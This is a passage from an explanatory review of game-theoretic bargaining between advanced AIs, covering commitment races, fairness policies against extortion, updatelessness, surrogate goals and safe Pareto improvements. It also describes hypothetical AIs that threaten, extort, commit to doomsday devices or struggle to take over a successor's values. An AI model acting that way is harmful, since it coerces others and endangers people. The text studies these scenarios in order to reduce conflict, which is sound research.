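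This works only if the fair sets have at least one outcome in common. Garrabrant and colleagues guarantee a common outcome by restricting which fair sets a player can have. Whatever the others do, a player must have some response that leaves it unexploited, and these responses must vary with the others' behaviour in a suitably continuous way. A standard fixed-point theorem then implies that in some combination of strategies, every player responds acceptably to the rest, so the outcome is in all the fair sets.

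The paper illustrates the procedure with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which being friendly lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If the players are friendly with probabilities *p* and *q*, their payoffs are 2*q* − *p* and 2*p* − *q*. If each player objects only when the other gets more, the mutually fair outcomes are those with *p* = *q*. Among these, both players do best when they are always friendly, which gives each a payoff of 1.

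In another example, each player thinks it should be friendly only 90 percent of the time while the other is always friendly. Each considers it fair to get 1.1 itself while the other gets 0.8. If its own payoff is below 1.1, it insists that the other's be below 0.8 by at least a tenth of its own shortfall. If both end up with the same payoff *u*, the best they can reach satisfies *u* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *u*), which gives *u* ≈ 0.77. Both players are then friendly about 77 percent of the time. Each gets less than the 1 they would get by agreeing on equality, but more than the 0 they would get from constant aggression.

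The procedure protects a player only from outcomes outside that player's own fair set. In a third example, the first player considers any outcome fair if the first player is always friendly, while the second objects only to getting less than the first. Every outcome in which the first player is always friendly is then mutually fair and lies on the Pareto frontier, so the procedure could give both players 1, or give the first −1 and the second 2.

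### Whether both sides would use the procedure

A concession procedure can leave both parties better off than a fight, yet one of them may still refuse to use it. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs: Friendly, which shares human values, and Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, and wouldn't mind a fight much anyway. If both agreed to make concessions, Friendly would no longer fear a fight and might demand more, so Clippy opts out.

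Suppose Clippy wants 80 of 100 units, thinks Friendly has a 90 percent chance of giving in, and would lose 10 in a fight. Clippy's expected value from opting out is 0.9 · 80 − 0.1 · 10 = 71. If Clippy opts in and Friendly responds by always insisting on half, a penalty of 0.1 would leave Clippy with 46.7.

DiGiovanni suggests that Friendly could commit to demanding no more if Clippy opts in than if it opts out. Clippy would still expect a 90 percent chance of getting 80, and would otherwise get 46.7 instead of losing 10. Opting in would have an expected value of 76.7 for Clippy, so it would agree. But Clippy must be able to verify the commitment, which means knowing what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had opted out. The solution also depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's decision to take part. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy is overconfident about Friendly backing down, but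 says that showing this would need a separate argument.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton return to the problem in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. They note that if every party uses Yudkowsky's procedure, each is guaranteed at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least, but that he didn't prove each party would choose to use it. Their own proof for a related method assumes that parties commit simultaneously and with perfect credibility, and that no party expects the others to bargain more aggressively because it has adopted the method. They call their assumptions about beliefs mild, but Clippy's belief about Friendly violates the last one.

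### From unfair offers to threats

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since both sides can do better than if the threatener carries out the threat. Samin therefore applies the Fair Policy to threats too. In his game of Chicken, if only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. He takes 2 as the fair payoff because each driver would average that if a coin toss decided who swerves.

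If the other driver commits to going straight, Samin's driver swerves 97 percent of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, less than it would have averaged by accepting the coin toss. Samin's driver averages about −4, compared with −1 if it always swerved and −100 if it never did. Making the crash ten times worse for both drivers barely changes the −4 average, because a much smaller chance of refusing to swerve is then enough to deter the other driver from committing.

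The policy does far worse against a threatener with little to lose. If the committed driver would lose only 1 in a crash, the other driver would have to refuse about half the time to deter the commitment, and would average about −50. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs never to give in. A target that follows this advice suffers the full harm every time it faces a threatener that has already committed.

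The target also has to distinguish threats from other actions that would harm it. A lender who repossesses a house after missed payments is acting in its own interest, so this isn't a threat, and an LDT agent (one that follows a logical decision theory) pays its mortgage. There is also no point in trying to deter a boulder that happens to be rolling down a hill. A critic replied that agents would then have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answers that an agent shouldn't swerve for a boulder that someone created to make it swerve. This rule is consistent, but an agent can follow it only if it knows where the boulder came from.

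Refusing a low offer can itself look like a threat, because the responder loses by refusing and does so only to influence the proposer. One reply is that the Fair Policy still lets the proposer have half, which is as much as either side could expect on average from cooperating, whereas an extortionist wants more. This distinction is clear in the 10-unit game but less helpful when the parties disagree about what is fair, because each can then see the other as the extortionist.

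Another commenter on Samin's post doubted that the policy would prevent threats even if everyone could recognise them. Targets and threateners each want a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, so that the other side will adapt, either by leaving the target alone or by giving in to the threat. The commenter allowed that cooperation between targets might favour them, but thought other asymmetries could favour threateners. Samin's calculations answer this doubt for threateners that examine the target's policy before choosing their own, but give no reason to expect threateners to do so.

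## Deciding when to commit and what to learn first

If Alice binds herself to demand 70 of the 100 units, and Bob finds out before he has chosen his own demand, he can take 30 or get nothing. If he cares only about his payoff, he takes the 30. If he had bound himself to demand 70 first, she would have had to settle for 30. Whoever commits first gets 40 units more than the other, so each wants to commit first.

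Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this incentive could lead powerful AIs into disaster. He is writing about *consequentialists*, by which he means agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, even when the other side created the danger on purpose. Reputation usually keeps this in check. A consequentialist child might refuse to hand over lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying. But reputation may not be enough when a single encounter matters more than all the later ones. The argument then goes as follows:

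1. A consequentialist that learns of a commitment adapts to it.
2. Each agent therefore gains by committing early and letting the other find out.
3. Each also gains by not finding out what the other has done until its own commitment is in place.
4. If both act on this, they commit in ignorance of each other, and their commitments may be incompatible.

"Early" here means early in the order in which agents learn things, which can differ from the order of events. If Alice commits on Monday, Bob goes second if he worked out on Sunday what she would do and adapted to it, but not if he commits on Tuesday without having heard. An agent can learn about an opponent by thinking about it, so an agent racing to commit early has a reason to stop thinking. This adds a collective-action problem to the bargaining problem, because both agents would make wiser commitments if both thought for longer, but each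 can gain by stopping a little sooner than the other.

Even purely defensive commitments can lead to disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

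People seldom fight to the death over how to divide something, but Kokotajlo doubts that this tells us much about AIs, whose commitments could be far more binding. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Things would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to the threat. He thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing disaster, though he does not claim that disaster is the most likely outcome.

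One reader objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side sees it. In Chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold can defeat an opponent who throws out the steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains anything by throwing out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is also a kind of commitment, because the driver will act on whatever he believed when he put it on. If he believed the other driver would swerve, he may crash.

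### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky answered Kokotajlo with the Fair Policy, which makes a greedy demand unprofitable even if the other side committed to it first, so going first has no advantage. He was also suspicious of any theory in which the agent that thinks less wins because it can commit sooner.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these situations well, but he worried about the AIs people will actually build. Developers might design an AI around one of the standard theories of rational choice, most of which are consequentialist in his sense. An AI might also pick up consequentialist habits early in its development, or learn them from tasks that involve no other agents, where those habits work well. By the time it was wise enough to change, it might already have made its commitments.

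Others doubted that anyone knows the right answer even in theory. One commenter, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, could not see how to generalise Yudkowsky's response to a particular game into a decision theory, and thought the solution might be that everyone races as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to resolve a basic structural issue, and said he had been describing properties that a solution should have.

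DiGiovanni objected that some opponents will have committed without first learning about the agent they face, because they expected most agents to give in. That may be a reasonable bet that happens to go wrong. An agent that refuses to give in can say that it wasn't exploited, since its opponent gained nothing, but it still suffers the conflict.

The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this drawback in 1984. Two people share an island, and one forces the other to work by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The victim escapes by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. Then the bomb's owner forgets this and threatens to set it off unless he gets a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and yet irrational to act on it.

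Soto also objected that an opponent can use Yudkowsky's method against him by penalising anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own, which gives them a reason to change theirs. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents won't play a game in which the more sophisticated party gets $9, and that against an opponent foolish enough to play it, he would refuse any offer below $9. But Soto pointed out that the refuser also loses the dollar it would have received. He saw the wish to deny sophisticated agents an advantage as another idea of fairness, which other agents might not share.

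### How many agents must refuse

Much of this dispute depends on how many agents refuse to give in. Suppose Alice has to choose her commitment before she knows what kind of agent Bob is. A share *g* of the agents she might meet refuse anything below 50, and the rest yield to a demand for 70 if she makes it first. If she demands 50, she gets 50 from all of them. If she commits to 70 and gets 0 in a conflict, she gets 70(1 − *g*) on average, which is better only if *g* is below 2/7, or about 0.29. If each side instead loses 100 in a conflict, she gets 70(1 − *g*) − 100*g* on average, which is better than 50 only if *g* is below about 0.12.

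The table gives the share of refusers at which a commitment stops paying, assuming that everyone else would yield to it.

| Cost of conflict to each side | Commitment to 60 | Commitment to 70 | Commitment to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

More agents have to refuse a greedier commitment to deter it, because it gains more from each agent who yields. If those who yield would accept a single unit, Alice could commit to demanding 99, and nearly half of all agents would have to refuse before her commitment stopped being worthwhile.

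Agents that insist on a fair share raise *g*. Agents that maximize expected value lower it, because they yield once they learn of a commitment. They may also make greedy commitments themselves, so their reasoning can both drive the race to commit first and reward the winners. If no agent refuses greedy demands on principle, only the risk of colliding with another commitment limits how many agents commit. Suppose every agent either commits to 70 or waits and adapts, and two agents that both wait split evenly. Committing then earns more on average than waiting as long as fewer than 40 percent of agents commit. At 40 percent, 16 percent of meetings end in a clash, and agents average 42 units whether they commit or wait.

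The mildest form of the Fair Policy does much less than flat refusal to stop the race to commit. If Alice commits to demanding 70, she still gets almost 50 on average against an agent using it. As with Yudkowsky's doves, a few agents that yield are therefore enough to make her commitment worthwhile, unless conflict harms her.

Refusing also hurts the agent that refuses. If 10 percent of agents have already committed to 70 and the rest will split evenly, an agent that yields averages 48 and one that refuses averages 45. An expected-value agent would rather yield and leave deterrence to others. This changes if Alice can see Bob's policy before she commits. She will then demand 70 only if he would yield, so by refusing he gets 50 from her instead of 30. Agents therefore have a selfish reason to refuse only if they can show their policies to others before the others commit.

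But Alice acts on her estimate of *g*, which may be wrong. If she thinks it is 0.2 when it is really 0.4, she expects to average 56 by committing to 70, but she averages 42 and clashes with two in five agents. Even if her estimate is right, she clashes with one in five. Two agents that both put *g* at 0.1 may commit to 70 at the same time and get nothing, because their commitments prevent them from accepting 30, even though neither objected to it in principle.

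Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic about *g*. He expected many agents to have acquired defences against exploitation from evolution, culture or training, so that bullying would mostly lead to damaging fights. A commenter was less hopeful, because people often give in to threats and AIs that learn from people might do the same. Kokotajlo answered that most people would pay a ransom for a relative, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. The commenter replied that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI to take over on its behalf. Neither had evidence of how advanced AIs would behave, and an AI deciding whether to commit might have little either.

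### Committing, looking or preparing

DiGiovanni's 2026 model breaks an agent's options down further. It divides events at a time *T*, when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to. After *T*, the programs determine what the agents demand and what they do if those demands clash. Before *T*, an agent can do one of three things at any moment:

- **Commit** to some constraint on the program it will use. The constraint can be as loose as never accepting less than half, or as tight as naming the exact program.
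- **Open or close an information channel**, such as a server that both sides trust, through which it would learn about the other's commitments.
- **Prepare**, by thinking more about strategy or by developing better ways to make commitments and verify them.

An agent can bind itself partially. For example, it could put a norm of impartial bargaining into a public model spec now and settle the exact demand later. It could also hand the remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. The agents can commit at different times, and their abilities can change over time. The model leaves out the choices of human developers, although whether a developer trains an AI to be cooperative might matter more than anything the AI does later.

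An agent that isn't ready to commit can benefit from closing the channel through which it would learn the other's demand. Suppose Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob might rush to make a high demand, hoping to influence her choice. If he can see that she has closed her channel, he knows the demand won't influence her and has less reason to make it. But he may close his own channel for the same reason, and then both commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

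Bob could try to avoid a clash by looking at Alice's program before choosing his own, but DiGiovanni explains why he may not want to. If Alice's program can tell whether Bob looked, she has a reason to include a clause that demands more if he did. An agent that looks first probably intends to adapt to what it finds, so she can expect him to concede. If she can't write such a clause, she can watch the server and commit to a high demand as soon as he has used it.

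Suppose that if Bob doesn't look, there is an 80 percent chance that Alice will demand 50 and a 20 percent chance that she will demand 70. Without looking, he can demand 50 and average 40. If he looks and this doesn't affect her demand, he can demand whatever she leaves, either 50 or 30, and average 46. But if her program has the clause, she demands 70 and he gets 30. Let *c* be the probability that an Alice who would otherwise have demanded 50 has included the clause. Bob then averages 46 − 16*c* by looking, which is better than committing without looking only if *c* is below 0.375.

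Bob might instead commit without looking, but choose a program that lowers its own demand if the two demands clash, say from 50 to 30. This has the same problem, because Alice has a reason to add a clause that demands 70 from any such program. With the same probabilities, the arithmetic is the same. Renegotiation programs avoid this problem by reacting to a clash only if the other side hasn't raised its demand because of them. Similar agents might also choose matching demands without any contact, but only if they reason very similarly, which earlier arguments gave reason to doubt.

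Bob is more willing to look when he would lose more in a clash. If he would lose 50 in the example, committing blind is worth only 30 on average, so looking is at least as good even if Alice is certain to have the clause. He is less willing to look when he is more confident that Alice will demand 50 if he doesn't. If he is 99 percent sure of that, and sure that she has the clause, he commits blind unless he would lose more than 1,950 in a clash.

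Alice also takes a risk, because Bob might look and then insist on half anyway. The clause benefits her only if more than 5/7 of the agents that look will concede, which is equivalent to the 2/7 threshold. DiGiovanni concludes only that these remedies can't guarantee compatible demands. He rejects the stronger claim that clashes, or even the risk of them, are inevitable or rational.

He also warns against treating all information as dangerous on the grounds that learning it means "moving second". Bob should ask how Alice's program would respond if he learned a particular fact. She may have a reason to punish him for reading her demand, but not for learning how the server works or that she has offered a procedure for limiting the damage if their demands clash.

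Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could keep studying the world and bargaining theory, but put off thinking in detail about what particular opponents are likely to commit to until it had found a policy with good general properties. Soto likewise thinks agents might notice that some areas of thought are usually safe to explore. Kokotajlo's plan requires an agent to recognise dangerous information before acquiring it, and general theory may already reveal a lot about likely opponents. The plan would still leave the agent better prepared than committing at once.

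### Whether updatelessness removes the need to hurry

An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that looked best before certain information arrived, and keeps to it afterwards. The usual example is a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, somebody asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100, and most agents that hadn't bound themselves would refuse. An updateless agent pays because paying on heads was part of the policy that looked best before the toss.

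In bargaining, an updateless agent can hold firm without a separate commitment. Suppose Bob's best policy, judged by his original beliefs, is to refuse anything below half. If he then learns that Alice has committed to 70, he still refuses. Yudkowsky therefore says that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless another agent punishes it for having learned something and accepts a loss to do so. The agent also does not have to list its commitments in advance, because when a situation arises, it can work out what it would have wanted to commit to. This removes one motive for rash commitments, the fear of giving in later.

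Updatelessness does not determine which policy the agent should adopt. Soto accepts that updateless agents can learn, but the trade-off between adapting to others and avoiding exploitation remains. Updateless agents still have to use their original beliefs to decide which of their actions should depend on what they learn.

Two updateless agents can therefore still crash in Chicken. In Samin's version, each driver gets −100 from a crash, and going straight has the higher expected value for a driver who is more than about 95 percent sure that the other will swerve. Suppose both drivers start out 96 percent sure, and both also think that a driver who reacts to what it sees will invite bullying. Each adopts the policy of going straight whatever it learns, so they crash even though both see beforehand that they will.

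Becoming updateless can itself be a rash commitment. Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once, and DiGiovanni models a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as another commitment an agent might make before *T*. An AI that becomes updateless too early ties its later behaviour to beliefs it formed when it knew very little. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

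Soto notes that if an agent learned everything first and then decided what to ignore, an opponent could still influence that decision, because it would depend on everything the agent had learned. One reader suggested that an agent could ignore observations in this way but always take account of its own calculations, so that thinking would never do it any harm. Soto answered that other agents might keep the advantages of ignoring calculations too, and that an agent that gave up those advantages could lose out to them.

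*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, addresses commitments that an agent made before it had thought of some important possibility. When their agent becomes aware of such a possibility, it works out what its original beliefs should have been if they had included it, then reevaluates the commitment using those revised beliefs. In one example, Alice discovers that somebody who predicts her choices might be "Crazy". The paper recommends that she ask what she should have believed with this possibility in mind, rather than defer to her less aware self.

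In the 100-unit game, suppose Alice expected 90 percent of agents to yield to a demand for 70 and 10 percent to refuse, so committing to 70 was worth 63 to her. She later realises that some agents might fight anyone who commits early to more than half, which had never occurred to her. If she decides that she should have expected 60 percent to yield, 10 percent to refuse and 30 percent to fight, the commitment was worth only 42, even if a fight does her no harm. An open-minded agent would drop the commitment and demand 50.

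But suppose she finds out only that Bob is one of the 10 percent who refuse. She had already considered that risk and accepted it, so her original beliefs don't change and she keeps demanding 70. Open-mindedness can therefore undo a commitment made because the agent overlooked a possibility, but not one based on an unlucky or badly judged bet. It wouldn't save the two drivers in Chicken, who had both thought of a crash and considered it unlikely. It also works only if the agent has left itself free to reconsider, which may make its commitment less convincing to others.

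### Commitment in practice

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested how people use commitments they can't take back. 288 students at Jena played ultimatum games over €12, for 16 rounds with a new partner each time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, nobody could commit. In another, the responder could first commit to a minimum share, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the last version, both players could commit at the same time.

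If everyone cares only about money, a responder who can commit should insist on €10, because the proposer will accept the remaining €2. The proposer gains nothing by committing, since it does at least as well by waiting to see the responder's commitment and matching it. But the students who played responder committed to about €6.45 on average, and none of them asked for €10. In the version where both players could commit, nearly all commitments in both roles were for €5 or €6 by the final rounds.

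Commitments also made agreement more likely. By the end, the agreement rate was higher than in the ordinary ultimatum game by 21 percentage points when only responders could commit and by 26 points when both could. With commitments, responders earned about €6 on average, compared with roughly €3.60 in the ultimatum game, while proposers earned about €6 in all three versions. Responders therefore gained mainly because fewer deals failed, not because they took more from proposers.

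People with the power to commit mostly used it to secure half. A general dislike of unequal outcomes doesn't fully explain these results, because proposers in the ultimatum game have almost the same power as a responder who alone can commit, but used it much more aggressively. Chlaß and Miettinen think it more likely that people reward others for leaving them good options and care about having equal opportunities.

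This is some evidence against the bleakest version of the commitment race, but the experiment left out much of what drives a race. Players could commit only at fixed moments, and they couldn't gain by acting sooner or by avoiding information about the other player. They also had time to learn. When both could commit, agreement became about 2 percentage points more common with each round. Two AIs that meet only once, with a great deal at stake, would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

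*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) studies commitments that a player can break at a loss. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the total available, each player decides whether to stick to its own demand or accept what the other has left for it. Accepting lowers a player's payoff by *k* for each unit of the excess. If both stick, they try again in the next round, and the delay makes any agreement worth less to them.

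Extremely unequal agreements can't survive under these rules. Suppose the players are about to agree on 100 for Alice and 0 for Bob, with *k* = 1 for both, and Alice values a unit in the next round at 0.8 of a unit now. If Bob demands 5 instead, conceding gives Alice 95 minus a cost of 5, or 90. She prefers that to waiting, which is worth at most 80. Bob's demand is credible because the original agreement gives him nothing, so conceding would leave him with less than nothing.

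Dutta then considers players who know each other well enough that they never settle into one pattern of play if both would prefer another that they expect to follow in other circumstances. These players agree immediately. If they are equally patient and have the same *k*, the ratio of Bob's share to Alice's must lie between *k*/(1 + *k*) and (1 + *k*)/*k*.

| Cost of conceding, *k* | Alice's possible shares |
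|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 to 66.7 |
| 10 | 47.6 to 52.4 |
| 100 | 49.8 to 50.2 |

As both parties lose more by conceding, the range shrinks to a single division. More generally, this division is the *Kalai solution*, which gives the parties gains in a fixed proportion and makes those gains as large as possible. The egalitarian rule is the special case with equal gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead takes the proportion from each party's best possible result. In Dutta's model, the proportion depends on the parties' patience and on how much each loses by conceding, relative to the other. If Alice always loses twice as much as Bob by conceding, and both losses become very large, she gets 66.7 and he gets 33.3. The same happens if their losses from conceding are equal but each round of delay takes half as much of an agreement's value from her as from him.

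The result assumes that the players know each other's patience and costs and play an equilibrium, which DiGiovanni thinks we shouldn't take for granted with AIs. It also assumes that they can retreat, however high the cost. If they can't concede at all, the model becomes a repeated version of the original demand game, with its huge range of equilibria. Advanced AIs that can bind themselves perfectly would be in that position. If AIs can only make retreat costly, each would like its own cost to be higher than the other's. Dutta takes the costs as given, so the model doesn't show what happens when the players compete to raise them.

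## Limiting the loss when demands turn out incompatible

None of the methods so far guarantees that Alice's and Bob's demands will be compatible. With a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI), the agents keep the demands they would have made anyway, but arrange in advance for a less destructive outcome if those demands clash. Both end up at least as well off as they would have been without the SPI, whatever their original strategies were. They don't have to agree on a fair division, because neither agent's demand changes.

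*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties about to go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery for it, with each party's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, one party would win the war 60 percent of the time, and fighting would cost each side 30. War gives them 30 and 10 on average, while the lottery gives them 60 and 40. Neither loses any bargaining power, because each has the same chance of getting the territory as it would in a war.

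DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on the subject, lists single combat as a possible historical precedent for such improvements, though he thinks the comparison has important limits.

### Improving a game without predicting how it will be played

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the formal idea. In its main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, discover oil in the desert between them. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. A commission can send an army or only the country's leader. A country with an army can invade one without, so both commissions will raise armies, and if both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

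The parliaments can avoid the war by giving their commissions binding public instructions. Each parliament tells its commission to send only the leader, but to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. The payoffs in the table are illustrative, with Aliceland's listed first.

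| What the commissions do | Original game, with armies | New game, as the commissions value it | New game, as the parliaments value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | 50, 50 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |
| Neither demands | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

The commissions face the same strategic problem as before under different labels, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will make the same choices. They also assume that removing options that are always worse than some other option doesn't affect play. If the commissions would have gone to war with probability *p*, each country now gains 150*p* on average, and the parliaments don't need to know what *p* is.

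In symbols, let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game the delegates are told to play. Π(Γ) is whatever outcome the delegates reach when they play Γ, and *u* lists the payoffs of that outcome according to the real preferences of the parties they represent. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty

where the inequality has to hold for every party. Comparing average payoffs would be a weaker test, but it would require a forecast of how the delegates will choose among several equilibria, and the parliaments delegated the decision because they had no such forecast.

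The argument depends on the assumption that delegates play the two games alike. A human commission that knows a clash between leaders is harmless might demand the desert more readily, regardless of its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying the commissions according to the new payoffs, and a developer might be able to build an AI delegate that actually has the preferences it is given.

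The argument also has a gap, which Oesterheld himself later pointed out. The new instructions are better for both countries than the default ones, but Aliceland might prefer some third set of instructions to either. DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap by looking for changes that improve on every strategy the parties might have used, rather than on one default.

Sometimes one party can make a safe improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that the second one manages. The first robot's owner would gain by having it steal, so the second robot wastes effort guarding the resource. If the owner commits the first robot not to steal, the guarding becomes unnecessary. A third party might use the same reasoning to decide which game others should play, the subject of *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025). These improvements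 can be hard to find, though. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions, deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is a goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent already cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Oesterheld. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the following year, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

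Suppose Bob threatens to destroy something Alice values at 100 units unless she gives him 30. He would lose 10 units by carrying out the threat, and she gives in to such threats 80 percent of the time. Before he makes the threat, she hands over her bargaining to a successor that also hates the existence of platinum spheres of one exact size. The successor gives in to threats to make such a sphere 80 percent of the time too. If Bob would lose only 9 units by making a sphere, he does slightly better by threatening to make one instead.

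| Bob's threat | Bob's average gain | Alice's average loss, by her original values |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy what Alice values | 0.8 · 30 − 0.2 · 10 = 22 | 0.8 · 30 + 0.2 · 100 = 44 |
| Make a platinum sphere | 0.8 · 30 − 0.2 · 9 = 22.2 | 0.8 · 30 = 24 |

Alice hands over 30 units as often as before. But when her successor refuses, the result is a platinum sphere, which harms nothing she originally cared about.

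DiGiovanni points out that Alice doesn't need to change her preferences if she can commit to responding as though she had. He calls her policy *α-concession-equivalent* if she is equally likely to give in to two equally credible threats, one against the surrogate goal and one against her original goal, when carrying out the second would be α times as bad for the threatener as carrying out the first. In the example, α is 10/9.

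Alice may need a higher α if Bob doubts her. If he thinks she would give in to a sphere threat only 75 percent of the time, he will prefer that threat only if making the sphere lowers his payoff by less than 2, which requires an α above 5. But the less a threat lowers Bob's payoff, the more attractive it is to make. If his doubts are unfounded and making a sphere lowers his payoff by 2, threatening Alice earns him 23.6 on average instead of 22. DiGiovanni expects a threatener to raise its demands only very slightly when α is close to 1, but the incentive to raise them grows with α.

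### Renegotiation programs

Agents that bargain through programs can build the improvement into the program itself. A *renegotiation program* consists of an ordinary program, called its default, and a procedure for replacing bad outcomes:

1. Check whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the default.
2. Work out what would happen if the two defaults faced each other.
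3. If the result would be wasteful, propose an outcome that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the other program proposes the same outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, keep the result of the defaults.

In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, are negotiating over what values to give a successor. Alice's default program demands 50 percent of the successor's values no matter what. Bob's demands 80 percent and triggers a doomsday device if she refuses. The demands total 130 percent, so the default programs would set off the device. If both programs renegotiate and both propose "attempt takeover, without any doomsday devices", Alice and Bob still fight for control, but by less destructive means.

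Suppose the device would leave each with −100, while an ordinary struggle for control is worth 10 to each on average. Renegotiating to replace the device with the struggle then makes each 110 better off on average, although neither has accepted the other's demand or lowered its own.

The procedure compares the two defaults, so Bob's default can't demand more from Alice just because her program renegotiates. A program that simply lowers its demand after a clash lacks this protection.

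DiGiovanni and colleagues adapt the definition of an SPI to this setting. Let *p* be the pair of programs the agents would have used, *f*(*p*) the pair they use after a change, and *U* their payoffs. The change is an SPI if *U*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*(*p*) for both agents and every possible *p*, and at least one agent does strictly better for some *p*. Adding the same renegotiation procedure to both programs satisfies this definition, because the procedure only replaces an outcome with one at least as good for both agents.

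### When expected-value agents would renegotiate

Alice may refuse a change that would make both sides better off, just as Clippy refused Yudkowsky's concession procedure. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore ask what she would choose if she maximised her expected payoff given her possibly mistaken beliefs about Bob's program.

Suppose she has a default in mind and is considering adding the renegotiation procedure. If Bob's program doesn't renegotiate, hers follows the default. If his does but the two proposals differ, both programs keep the result of their defaults. If the proposals match, she does at least as well as she would have done. So she can't lose by adding the procedure, as long as his program doesn't treat her worse for having it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under this no-punishment assumption, an agent always likes some renegotiation program at least as much as any program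 without one. (They assume that an agent that is indifferent chooses to renegotiate.)

This result doesn't determine which improvement the agents will propose. Alice might want to replace the doomsday outcome with an even split, and Bob might want to replace it with 80 percent for himself. Either split is far better for both agents than the −100 each gets from the doomsday outcome, but the proposals don't match, so the device goes off. Agreeing on an improvement is the original bargaining problem again, and Oesterheld and Conitzer call it the *SPI selection problem*.

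DiGiovanni and colleagues have a partial solution. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and a rule that both programs share picks an efficient outcome from those the sets have in common. The agents have to choose the same rule, but neither has a reason to prefer one rule over another. If one set contains only 50–50 and the other only 20–80, they still have nothing in common, so the solution depends on what else the agents have reason to include.

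The answer depends on the *Pareto meet minimum*, which is each party's lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier. When Alice and Bob divide 100 units, it is 0 for each. If they would otherwise get −100 each, Alice can add to her set every outcome that gives Bob exactly 0 and her at least 0, and Bob can do the same with the roles reversed. Their sets then have one outcome in common, in which both get 0 and nobody sets off the device.

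Alice can add these outcomes safely because none gives Bob more than the efficient agreement he likes least, so he gains nothing by rejecting her better proposals to get them. But if she added a 40–60 split as a fallback, he would have a reason to drop 50–50 from his own set so that the rule would pick 40–60. Her set also has to depend on his program, because an outcome that prevents a disaster against one program might replace a better agreement with another.

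The main theorem is that if the agents are certain nobody will punish such additions, each considers its extended program at least as good as its original one. If both extend their programs, each is guaranteed at least its Pareto meet minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that nothing higher can be guaranteed, because in any game where the parties' interests partly conflict, the agents may hold beliefs that leave them with no more than this minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

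### What the guarantee is worth

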